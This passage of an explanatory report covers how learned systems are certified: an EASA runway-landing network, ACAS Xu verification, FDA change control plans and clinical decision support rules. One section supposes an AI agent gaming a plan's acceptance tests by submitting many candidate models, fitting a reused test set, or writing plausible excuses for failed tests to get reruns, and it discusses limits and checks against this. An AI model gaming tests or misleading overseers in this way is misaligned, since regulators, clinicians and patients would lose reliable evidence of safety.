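The median error was about four times as large on new runways as on random pictures from the training flights. The last column is more worrying because it shows that the network was far too confident on new runways, where it was least accurate. If the stated uncertainties were right, about 68% of errors would fall within one standard deviation, but only 22% did. The system relies partly on that confidence to decide when to withhold guidance. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the model had "memorized some aspects of the runways in the training set" and needed further development.

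The team also examined the pictures with the largest errors. In some, the runway was so far away that its sides looked almost parallel. Others were taken closer to the runway than the ODD allows. At least one had been labeled incorrectly by the human annotator, and the network's output was correct.

The engineers tested which parts of a picture mattered by blurring one small square at a time and measuring how far the calculated position moved. The runway's corners and edges and the horizon usually mattered most, as an engineer would hope. But at Buochs, the surroundings became more important as the aircraft got closer.

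In March 2021, the team flew 18 test approaches in Florida with FAA staff present. The system did well on most, including all three approaches to one runway it had never been trained on. On two approaches to another new runway, it could not determine which of two parallel runways was correct, reported high uncertainty and gave no guidance. While cruising between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway. The team had switched off the detector for unfamiliar images because it was unfinished. FAA pilots also reported seeing a runway in the evening that the system failed to detect. Eighteen approaches are far too few to establish a failure rate.

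The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a usable test set. Daedalean set recordings aside for one but never annotated them, so the validation sets took its place. Developers had already used those sets to choose between models, which tends to inflate the results. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the project was not a full certification exercise.

EASA includes the landing aid as a worked example in Issue 02 and says it could contribute to failures up to the hazardous class. Such failures normally require Level B, and EASA's initial limits exclude learned components at that level. EASA would therefore probably not approve the landing aid unless its makers could show that its failures would do less harm.

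### How much a test can guarantee

EASA has called a generalisation guarantee "a crucial characteristic" of learning assurance. The simplest guarantee applies to a model that engineers have already fixed. They test it on *n* pictures, drawn independently from the conditions it will meet in service, and count each answer as right or wrong. An answer might be wrong if it misses by more than one degree, for example. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then says that with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured and true error rates differ by at most:

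ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*)), which means that *n* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) pictures are enough.

For a gap of 0.001 and a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong (δ = 10⁻⁶), *n* is 14.5 / 0.000002, or about 7.3 million pictures. Daedalean's camera takes about 540 pictures on a 90-second approach, so collecting 7.3 million would take about 13,400 approaches. Annotating them at 20 seconds each would take about 40,000 hours. With only 2,000 pictures, roughly the size of each of Daedalean's validation sets, the gap at the same confidence is 0.06. A network with a measured error rate of 1% could then have a true rate of 7%.

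A model that makes no errors in the test needs much less test data. By the zero-failure calculation used for conventional software, about 13,800 independent, error-free pictures would show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 0.001. But the landing network does make errors, and 0.001 per picture is still very high by aviation standards. The filter can smooth out an isolated bad estimate, so engineers need to know how long errors last as well as how often they occur.

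#### Why bounds on training are looser

The formula no longer holds if engineers use the same pictures to choose the model. If they compare *K* models and keep the best, the guarantee must cover all *K* at once, so ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2*K*/δ). For 100 candidates, this raises the requirement only from 7.3 million pictures to about 9.6 million.

Training, however, selects from a vastly larger number of possible models. If each of the 2.25 million weights takes up 32 bits, one of the extractor's networks has 2^72,000,000 possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 50 million. A gap of 0.001 would then require about 25 trillion independent training pictures. With 200,000 pictures, the formula gives a gap of about 11, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Mathematicians have found tighter bounds by accounting for how training works, but for large networks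 these are often still too loose to help. An untouched test set avoids the problem, so it matters a great deal that Daedalean's is missing.

#### Why video frames count for less

The formula also assumes that the pictures are independent, which neighbouring video frames are not. In the NASA slides *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat warns that randomly splitting a video's frames between training and testing leads to large overconfidence in a network's accuracy. Brat's team instead divided its videos into blocks and discarded the frames at the edges of each test block.

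Even well-separated frames from one approach share the same runway, weather and light. If a whole approach counts as one independent sample, 7.3 million samples would take about 180,000 hours of flying. For testing whether the system works at new airports, the natural unit to sample is the airport. A test at 14 new airports, as many as Daedalean used for all its data, would leave a gap of 0.36 even at 95% confidence.

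The pictures a network receives in service may also differ from anything in the test set. Brat's team therefore built a series of test sets that were less and less like the training data and measured how quickly performance fell. The results give engineers a sense of how much change a network can tolerate, but not a guarantee.

EASA's MLEAP project looked for better methods between 2022 and 2024, but still left judgements of data completeness largely to experts. It found that theoretical generalisation bounds have limited practical use for deep networks, which leaves careful testing as the main evidence. It recommended assessing robustness with both statistical tests and formal proofs, because proofs become much harder as networks grow. The networks in ACAS Xu, one of the project's test cases, are small enough for such proofs.

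### What engineers can prove about ACAS Xu

ACAS X is a family of systems that advise how to avoid a mid-air collision, and ACAS Xu is the version for uncrewed aircraft. ACAS Xu looks up its advice in a table calculated in advance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* explains that the ACAS X data are difficult to fit on current certified hardware, so researchers have tried compressing them with neural networks. For ACAS Xu, they replaced a table of about two gigabytes with 45 networks that together take up less than three megabytes.

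Each network has only 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 weights. It receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible instructions, which are to do nothing or to make a weak or strong turn left or right.

Engineers can specify this task much more precisely than the task of finding a runway. Every input has a physical meaning, and the original table supplies the correct answer for each of its entries. Engineers can also write safety requirements as inequalities, such as the requirement that the network must never recommend doing nothing when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching.

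In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that can check such requirements for every input in a given range. Each hidden neuron in these networks either passes on a positive number unchanged or outputs zero. Once it is fixed which of these two states each neuron is in, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰, too many to check one by one.

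Reluplex therefore starts by searching for an input that breaks the requirement, without fixing the neurons' states. It splits the problem into two cases only when it needs a particular neuron's state to make progress, and it discards any case that leads to a contradiction. If it discards every case, the requirement holds for every input in the range, including untested ones. Otherwise, it produces an input that breaks the requirement. Reluplex proved some of the properties that Katz and colleagues chose, found violations of others, and ran out of time on a few. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, so engineers must separately account for rounding in the aircraft's computer.

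By 2025, leading verification tools such as α,β-CROWN could check most of the standard ACAS Xu properties quickly and could handle some image networks with millions of weights. For image networks, however, they mostly prove local robustness, meaning that no change below a set size to the pixels of a particular picture will alter the network's output. Proving this for ten thousand runway pictures does not establish that the network will find the runway in the next one. Nobody knows how to define "contains a runway" as a set of inequalities over pixels, so even a faster tool would have no complete requirement to check.

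Brat describes a NASA tool called Prophecy, which analyses a trained network, proposes rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the output will have this property", and then tries to prove them. This could help engineers discover how a network behaves, but they would still have to judge whether the behaviour a proven rule describes is safe.

Compression creates a further difficulty because the networks do not reproduce the original data perfectly. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* describes a hybrid design called Safety Net, which combines neural networks with a conventional component to preserve the correct advice. As with the ice advisor's backup probe, part of the assurance comes from outside the learned component.

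### Certification and human understanding

Neither network appears to have been approved for use in a certified aircraft at any assurance level. Daedalean's test system ran on development hardware and experimental software that the company had not written to meet DO-178C. Special conditions allow approval before binding rules exist, but there seems to be no public example of a comparable learned flight function being approved this way.

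For the landing aid, people understood the purpose and operating limits well. They also knew a lot about the data and the training, although without a test set they could not reliably judge how well the network generalised. They did not understand the mechanism. The engineers could identify which parts of a picture influenced the answer, but they could not state the rule that produced it or predict how the network would behave at a new airport.

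People came closer to understanding how the ACAS Xu networks work. A proof lets an engineer predict some aspects of a network's behaviour across a range of inputs, which is part of understanding how it works. But it does not explain why the network prefers a left turn to a right one in a particular encounter, and engineers would have to repeat the proof if they retrained the network.

Like EASA's objectives, this evidence does not depend on who designed the network. The test results and proofs would be just as valid if an AI agent had chosen the architecture and run every training experiment. Human judgement mattered most in setting the operating limits, checking the data and deciding which properties to prove.

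## FDA predetermined change control plans

EASA requires aircraft makers to verify a network again after retraining. This need arises more often in medical software, because hospitals buy new scanners, patients differ from place to place, and each month of use can supply more training data. Learned systems are also far more common in medicine than in aircraft. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* puts the number of AI devices authorised in the United States at fewer than 100 in 2018 and more than 1,247 by mid-2025.

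The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices that use AI, some of which consist only of software. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires more evidence. Companies use the De Novo process for new kinds of lower-risk devices that have no predicate.

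A company normally has to apply to the FDA again before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, whichever route it used first. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, this problem led the FDA to propose predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in 2019. In a PCCP, which is part of the application for the device, the company describes future changes and the tests they must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again.

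### The law and the guidance

Congress gave these plans a legal basis on 29 December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A company that changes its device in line with an authorised plan does not need a new 510(k) or a supplement to its premarket approval. The changed device must keep its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require the company to label the device for safe use as it changes, give notice if the device stops working as intended, and meet specified performance requirements.

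The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, finalised on 4 December 2024, gives the details. The guidance is not binding, so a company can propose another way to satisfy the law. Once the FDA authorises a plan, however, the plan becomes binding in practice. If the maker departs from it, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can then seize it or seek an injunction.

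The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and that version appears to be the current one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three-part plan and six examples. According to the FDA Group, a consultancy, the FDA removed references to Biden-era AI policy.

The rules around the guidance have changed more than the guidance itself. A new regulation on manufacturers' quality systems took effect on 2 February 2026 and brought US requirements closer to the international standard, ISO 13485. RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance* describes an August 2024 draft that would extend the plans to medical devices in general, and Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists finishing it among the FDA's priorities for 2026. In August 2026, the agency opened a separate discussion of generative AI devices. The International Medical Device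 Regulators Forum has finalised principles for other countries that want to adopt such plans, as RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports.

### A plan for an intensive-care alarm

The FDA illustrates its guidance with six hypothetical devices. One is an alarm for intensive-care units. A learned model checks the heart trace, blood pressure and blood oxygen readings from the bedside monitor for patterns that appear as a patient becomes unstable, and the alarm sounds when it finds one. The maker wants to retrain the model on more data so that it raises fewer false alarms without missing more unstable patients.

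In the first part of the plan, the description of modifications, the maker lists each change it intends to make, the reason for it, and the performance it expects afterwards. The maker also states how often it will update the device, whether software or people will carry out the update, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The number matters because changes combine, so five changes that the maker can make independently allow 32 versions of the device.

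#### The modification protocol

The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components.

Data management covers where new recordings will come from and how the maker will keep test data separate from training data. The FDA prefers test data from several hospitals that did not supply training data. The maker must also explain its reference standard, the method for deciding the right answer. For the alarm, that might be a panel of doctors reviewing each recording to judge whether the patient had become unstable.

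Under retraining practices, the maker identifies which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured drift in patients' readings. If the maker plans to change the network's structure, for instance by adding layers, it should justify each change. The maker does not have to explain what the new weights do.

The maker then describes how it will evaluate performance, including the measurements, statistical tests and pass marks. For the alarm, the false alarm rate must fall significantly, while sensitivity, the share of unstable patients the alarm detects, must stay within a "non-inferiority margin" of the original. The margin is the largest drop in sensitivity the maker will accept, and the test must rule out a larger drop with reasonable confidence.

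The FDA leaves the alarm's numbers blank, but suppose the margin is 3 percentage points. The maker runs the old and new versions on recordings from *n* patients who became unstable. Both detect the same number of patients overall, but they disagree about 6% of them. The lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity is then roughly:

−1.645 × √(0.06/*n*)

With 100 patients the limit is −4.0 points, so the new version fails, even though it did as well as the old one in the test. With 1,000 patients the limit is −1.3 points and it passes. If the two versions do equally well, the maker needs about 180 such patients to pass. A wider margin would let the new version pass with fewer patients, but could also let through a model that is noticeably worse. Choosing the margin is therefore a medical judgement about how many missed patients to accept in exchange for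 fewer false alarms.

Small losses could also add up. If each update had to match only the version before it, five updates that each lost 2 points would leave the alarm 10 points worse, though no single update breached the margin. To prevent this, the FDA has the maker test each new version against both the latest version and the original.

If a model misses its pass mark, the maker must record the failure and leave the old version in place. Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change* that the final guidance applies this rule only to an "unresolvable" failure. The maker may test again if it investigates and finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

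The last component, update procedures, covers how the maker will install a new version, what it will tell users, how it will monitor the device's performance, and whether it can restore an earlier version. A table links every planned change to the methods for all four components, including how the maker will test and release it, whereas DO-178C traces requirements to code.

#### The impact assessment

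In the third part of the plan, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some groups of patients. It compares each changed version of the device with the unmodified one, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For the alarm, the maker might ask whether nurses who hear fewer false alarms will respond faster, and whether the retrained model does worse on a group of patients that is rare in the new data.

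#### Inside and outside the plan

In the FDA's first scenario, the maker collects data and retrains the model as the protocol prescribes. False alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin. The maker updates the label, tells users and documents the change in its own quality system. It does not need to file anything with the FDA before releasing the new version.

In the second scenario, the maker again retrains the model by the protocol. Sensitivity and the false alarm rate stay the same, but the maker notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The maker has to apply again because the plan covered detecting instability and included no agreed way to test predictions. The FDA asks for evidence that the predictions are good enough for the new claim, but not for an explanation of how training produced an ability that nobody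 designed.

### Which changes qualify

The FDA considers three broad types of change suitable for a plan: retraining that improves measured performance, new sources of input such as another model of scanner, and some changes in use, such as support for a group of patients who were already covered but poorly represented in the original data. The other hypothetical devices show which changes the agency would and would not allow under a plan.

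| Device | Change inside the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion analysis for doctors | Support for two more smartphones whose cameras meet a set minimum | Heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
| Ventilator setting advice | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, judged against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
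| Shoulder ultrasound aid | More accurate detection of abnormalities | A new claim of better performance in some children |
| Feeding tube check on X-rays | Higher sensitivity and support for more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs |
| Cancer imaging with a drug | Faster detection at the same accuracy | A new patient population or a different drug dose |

A plan cannot change a device's intended use, because the FDA weighed the device's benefits and risks for one purpose. A doctor who uses the skin software can examine the lesion and overrule a reassuring result, while a patient who gets the same result might skip an appointment. Testing the software on more pictures would not measure that risk. The FDA is slightly more flexible about indications for use, which specify the conditions and patients the device is for. It thinks most changes to them are too hard to judge in advance,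 but may accept some, such as naming an additional device the software works with.

The ventilator example shows that the method can matter as much as the change. The plan listed the retraining, but the maker could not obtain the reference standard it had promised. Even if the new model performs well, it has passed a different test from the one the FDA agreed to.

A plan can include updates that the software makes automatically. The FDA calls this an evolving area with "an additional degree of complexity" and suggests that makers limit how far such updates can go. It also recommends that makers discuss them with the agency before submitting an application. EASA's Issue 02, by contrast, rules out learning in service.

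Updates can also differ between hospitals or between patients. The maker must then explain which local conditions justify a separate version, and its labelling should cover the version each site has. Local updates are harder to test. If a hospital sees 50 unstable patients a year, it would take more than three and a half years to collect the 180 that the alarm's test needs. A maker could pool data from similar hospitals, but the test would then no longer measure how well the model works at that particular hospital.

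### A real update under a plan

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, is software that reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 through the De Novo process, together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which IMVARIA developed under that plan. At least one author is affiliated with IMVARIA.

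The update changed the software's design and inputs rather than just retraining the old network. The first version used only the scan. The second version adds another kind of network, a vision transformer, which relates every region of the scan to every other. This version also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If the breathing test is missing, the software uses the first version.

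IMVARIA had set the acceptance tests beforehand. Sensitivity had to exceed 30% and specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears, had to exceed 80%. Neither could fall more than 10 percentage points below the first version's. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease and wrongly flagged 26 of the 217 without it. The old version identified 34 and wrongly flagged 29.

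The second version passed comfortably, but such small differences could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. The 10-point margin was also generous, at about a quarter of the first version's sensitivity of 41%. By a rough calculation, a version that missed four more of the 83 patients than the first could still have passed.

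Testing both versions on the same 300 patients removes differences between groups of patients, and none of the 300 had been in the training data. But they were the patients in the first version's main study, so the company already knew how its software had done on them. The FDA asks makers who reuse a test set how they will stop such knowledge from biasing later versions. The patients' records also date from 2005 to 2018, but the agency wants performance figures to reflect current patients and care.

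The paper does not fully describe the second version's design or training procedure, because IMVARIA keeps the full details secret. The FDA may have seen more, but its authorisation rests on the permitted change and the test results. Neither requires anyone to explain why the new network reaches a particular diagnosis.

### How many devices have a plan

Few makers have followed IMVARIA. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, searched the FDA's databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found that 43 of 794 (5.4%) had plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 16.7% (28 of 168 devices).

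A third count makes these figures hard to reconcile. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* lists 34 AI devices with plans in radiology, the largest field, up to April 2026. Of these, 22 were cleared in 2025. Adding them to the 28 from 2024 gives 50, which already exceeds Dabek's 43 for three years. Inconsistent records may explain part of the discrepancy, since the FDA's database and its published summary disagreed for nine of the 34 devices. By any of these counts, plans are still uncommon, though their number is rising.

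Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suspect barriers that nobody has yet identified. The law firm Ropes & Gray suggests that these may include the work needed up front to write a plan and uncertainty about how many changes the FDA will accept in one. It also suggests that the agency's habit of settling important questions privately with each company could lead to inconsistent advice and deter some companies. Manufacturers had also asked to add plans through the Special 510(k), a quicker process for changes to a company's own device. The FDA refused, though it may accept that process for revising an existing plan.

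The public sees only part of each plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that, of the plans Dabek's team examined, 90% had a public list of changes, 83% a public account of the protocol, and 72% a public impact assessment. Also, 72% disclosed all the elements the team looked for. These figures count only whether an element was mentioned, but the radiology review scored the summaries for completeness on an eight-point scale. The average was 5, and some scored zero.

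There is also no readily available public count of the updates companies have made under their plans. A company that stays within its plan keeps the records of its updates itself, so outsiders mostly depend on labels, release notes and papers like the one on Fibresolve.

### Weak evidence at the starting point

A plan compares each new version with the first, so it can be only as reassuring as the evidence for the first. For many AI devices, that evidence is thin. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* finds that clinical performance studies were reported for only half of the devices at the time of authorisation. For a quarter, the documents explicitly stated that no such study had been done. Most of the studies used existing records, and only 2% were randomised trials. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* attributes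 the lack of evidence to the 510(k) process, in which a device can inherit gaps in evidence from its predicate and pass them on to the next device.

Recalls offer some evidence on whether clinical validation matters. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and the year of clearance.

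*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the raw figures. Companies had recalled 43 of 903 devices, including 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other differences between devices, however, the estimated risk of recall within a year for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely. Whether a product included hardware was a stronger predictor of recall. Companies had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, but 2.1% of standalone software.

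These studies support asking for better clinical evidence, but they cannot show how much that evidence would reduce the difference in recalls. A recall may also be unrelated to the learned function. Neither study compared devices with and without change plans, so nobody yet knows whether updates under a plan cause more problems or fewer.

The FDA says a plan does not change the standard for authorising a device. It must be satisfied with the device and every listed change before it authorises the plan. If a predicate device has a plan, the law requires a competitor to compare its own device with the predicate as originally authorised, without any changes made under the plan. The FDA also recently refused a petition for a 510(k) exemption covering software that helps radiologists find abnormalities. None of this requires the maker of an existing device to run the clinical study it skipped.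 Lee and colleagues propose requiring studies that follow new patients, or making clearances expire unless the maker supplies confirming data.

### Monitoring and what users learn

Drift can also begin after release, as patients, equipment or medical practice change. The radiology review found that none of the public summaries for the 34 devices described continuous performance monitoring or specified how much drift would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may contain both, since the FDA asks for a monitoring plan and lists retraining triggers among the details a maker should give, but doctors and hospitals cannot check whether they do. The review proposes making standardised reporting of these controls a condition of authorising a plan.

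In 2025 the FDA addressed monitoring for drift again in draft guidance, which *From Bench to Bedside* describes as covering plans to detect and respond to problems after release. Some critics think too much monitoring is the greater danger. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) argues for extra surveillance only where a device's outputs are unpredictable and could cause meaningful harm to patients, with ordinary safety processes for the rest. This would save makers of low-risk software some money, but someone would have to decide which devices are predictable, which is hard when nobody has measured how a learned system behaves at new hospitals.

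Users may also fail to notice that a device has changed. The FDA recommends that labels mention the plan and describe each update, including the new performance and the supporting data. Among the plans with a public scheme for notifying users, 70% relied on changes to labels or instructions, according to Eglovitch. A third used messages on the device's screen, 30% contacted users directly and 18% published release notes. A radiologist who has used a program for two years may not reread its instructions, and so could easily miss an update announced only on the label. The FDA lets makers leave trade secrets out of labels and public summaries, which protects their investment but limits what a hospital can find out before it installs an update.

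### Whether an AI could write and carry out the plan

Under a PCCP, people can keep control of what a device is for, which changes its maker may make and how good a new version must be, by deciding these things before the new version exists. The FDA reviews the plan and cites it by title and version number in the authorisation letter. The company's quality system then governs each update, and the company must review, approve and document design changes. The people involved need to understand the device's purpose, the data and the tests, but not the mechanism that training produces.

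Like EASA, the FDA addresses companies and does not require a person to do the work. An AI agent could propose the changes, write the protocol and suggest the margins. It could then gather data, retrain the model, run the tests and, if the plan allows automatic updates, install the result. The agency asks makers whether they will automate their data checks or their reference standard, but it does not forbid either. Humans would still contribute through the FDA's review of the plan, the company's legal responsibility for following it, and the judgement of any clinicians who supply the reference standard.

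Automation would make the acceptance tests less reliable. Engineers might retrain the intensive-care alarm twice a year, while an agent could produce hundreds of candidates in a week. With the alarm's 95% confidence limit, a model whose true loss of sensitivity is exactly 3 points has about a 5% chance of passing. If an agent submitted 20 such models, each tested on fresh data, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Reusing one test set would require less data, but the agent could gradually learn which models score well on it.

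A plan can guard against this by limiting the number of attempts and keeping the test data out of the agent's reach. The exception for resolvable failures is harder to police, because an agent that can write a plausible explanation for each failed test could ask to rerun it. Someone at the company would have to know enough about the data and the model to reject a bad explanation. The company keeps these records itself, so the FDA might not see the explanation until its next inspection.

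## Generative and agentic medical software

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) suits a device whose maker can list its changes in advance and test each one. Large language models are a poor fit because people can ask them almost anything and the answers vary. AI agents are a worse fit because they also act on their answers. A plan or test is necessary only if the software counts as a medical device, which in the United States depends partly on whether a doctor can check its advice.

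### The exemption for decision support

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excluded some software that advises health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions that software must meet to qualify for this exclusion.

| Condition | What the law requires | Software that fails |
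|---|---|---|
| Inputs | It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors | A program that reads CT scans or heart traces |
| Information | It works with medical information about a patient or general medical knowledge | A program that uses data with no accepted relevance to the patient's care |
| Recommendation | It supports a health professional's decision | A program that advises patients directly |
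| Independent review | It lets the professional review the basis of its advice, so as not to rely mainly on it | A program that hides its inputs or supports decisions too urgent to review |

The FDA regulates functions, so one general model can perform both regulated and unregulated ones without any change to its weights. Suppose a hospital adds an assistant built on a language model to its patient records. A doctor asks which antibiotic suits a patient, given the symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the assistant shows the basis of its answer well enough, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. Analysing a chest X-ray that the doctor uploads is a device function, as are advising a patient at home and raising an alarm for sepsis.

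Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes the full guidance. Under the independent-review condition, the FDA wants makers to tell doctors what the software is for, which inputs it uses, and how its developers built and validated it. For each patient, the software should present the relevant facts and point out any that are missing.

In one of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up options after a routine mammogram. Although the decision is not urgent, the program is still a device because the doctor cannot see which facts it took from the record or which variables most influenced its advice. The doctor also lacks the details needed to judge whether the training and validation data were independent and whether the results apply to other patients.

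This condition requires more understanding than a PCCP does. The doctor needs to know the software's purpose, something about its development, and a little about how it reached this particular answer. But nobody has to explain the weights, and the FDA does not specify how to check that the variables a program lists are the ones that drove its output. A language model can produce a convincing list of reasons whether or not they drove its output. Bloomfield's worry about fluent safety arguments also applies to a busy doctor reading a fluent explanation. Software can meet the condition even if few doctors ever review its reasons, because the condition concerns what the maker intends doctors to be able to do.

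The exemption lets a maker sell software without the FDA's permission if doctors can check the software's advice and it meets the other conditions. If doctors cannot check the advice, the maker can still apply for authorisation, and the FDA will judge the product mostly on its test results. The law therefore encourages makers to explain their software to doctors, but does not ban unexplained software.

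#### What changed in 2026

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The agency had held that software giving one answer instead of a list of options failed the recommendation condition. It still reads the law that way, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. In one example, a program usually lists several possible diagnoses but gives a single one when the alternatives are highly improbable. The program's own estimate of how likely the alternatives are then helps determine whether it stays within the policy.

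Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA also moved its limit on urgent decisions from the recommendation condition to the independent review condition, since a doctor in a hurry has no time to check. The law firm sees little practical difference and notes that the FDA still has not defined "time critical". The National Law Review adds that the agency will now also consider how automated the software is. The FDA's reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough thought, which grows under time pressure.

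### What the FDA has asked about generative AI

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee held its first meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024 to discuss generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content resembling the data they learned from. Craven's *Generative AI* (2024) reports that the first day covered testing before sale and risk management, and that participants sometimes disagreed about the FDA's role. It also reports that on the second day members made recommendations on monitoring after sale, which the committee's chair described as a chance to think about "infrastructure and guardrails". Jones Day's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Discusses Total Product Lifecycle Considerations* (2024) concludes from the meeting that generative devices may need extra controls throughout their life. The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss digital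 mental health devices.

In August 2026, the FDA followed these meetings with a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance, and the agency leaves open whether it has the legal authority to carry out the ideas in it. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the paper in detail.

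The FDA would grade each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department would rank high, although both are only advice. An agent that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Functions with higher grades would need more evidence.

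Makers would gather that evidence much as medicine assesses doctors. They would first put the finished product through up to ten kinds of benchmark test, of skills such as clinical knowledge, dose calculation and deciding when to refer a patient. They would then confirm its performance in more realistic settings, from replaying old cases to running a trial. For agents, the benchmarks would cover planning within safe limits, detecting when a tool has returned an error, and stopping for human approval before an irreversible action.

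None of these tests requires anyone to explain how the model works. Doctors are also examined without anyone seeing how they think, but exam results are less reliable evidence of what a model can do. An exam can sample a doctor's knowledge because people who answer hard questions well seldom fail easier versions of them. Language models sometimes do, so the FDA would have makers repeat questions, reword them and change the order of the information. A model can also change after it has passed. Many makers will rent their model from another company, which may update it without asking them, and the FDA asks how makers should detect and respond to such updates. The model's developer could give the agency confidential information about it, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing this information would not authorise the model for any medical use.

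The most important question in the paper may be whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, had proposed this at the 2024 meeting and argues that monitoring catches failures no earlier study could predict. That is true of some failures, but patients are harmed by those that monitoring finds late. Lenz (2026) observes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has accepted the principle before but been reluctant to apply it. The agency also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, in which case people would still have to check the agents.

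Lenz also raises the more basic problem that the FDA discusses how to test generative devices but not how to write design inputs for a product with open-ended outputs. Design inputs are the documented requirements that state what a device must do, and its pass marks should come from them. Aviation engineers have the same difficulty with a network that finds runways, but they can at least say what a correct answer is. In a conversation about chest pain, several different replies may be acceptable, and a panel of clinicians may disagree about which.

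RAPS's *GenAI* describes competing advice in the more than 500 comments the FDA had received by then. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but recommends refining them. According to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, some lawyers doubt how far the agency's authority extends over products that can do a doctor's work. The FDA has not proposed separate rules for agents, and it says some of them may not be devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away, since the main guidance that grew out of the FDA's 2019 paper on AI devices took years. In the meantime, the FDA is setting precedents through individual clearances.

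### Two clearances built on general models

#### An insulin adviser that talks

UpDoc is an app for adults with type 2 diabetes. Patients report their blood sugar by voice or text, and the app tells them how much insulin to take under a plan their clinician has set. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* quotes the maker's announcement, six months later, that UpDoc was the first cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". According to McGuireWoods, the company describes its wider platform as "agentic" and able to carry out various care tasks.

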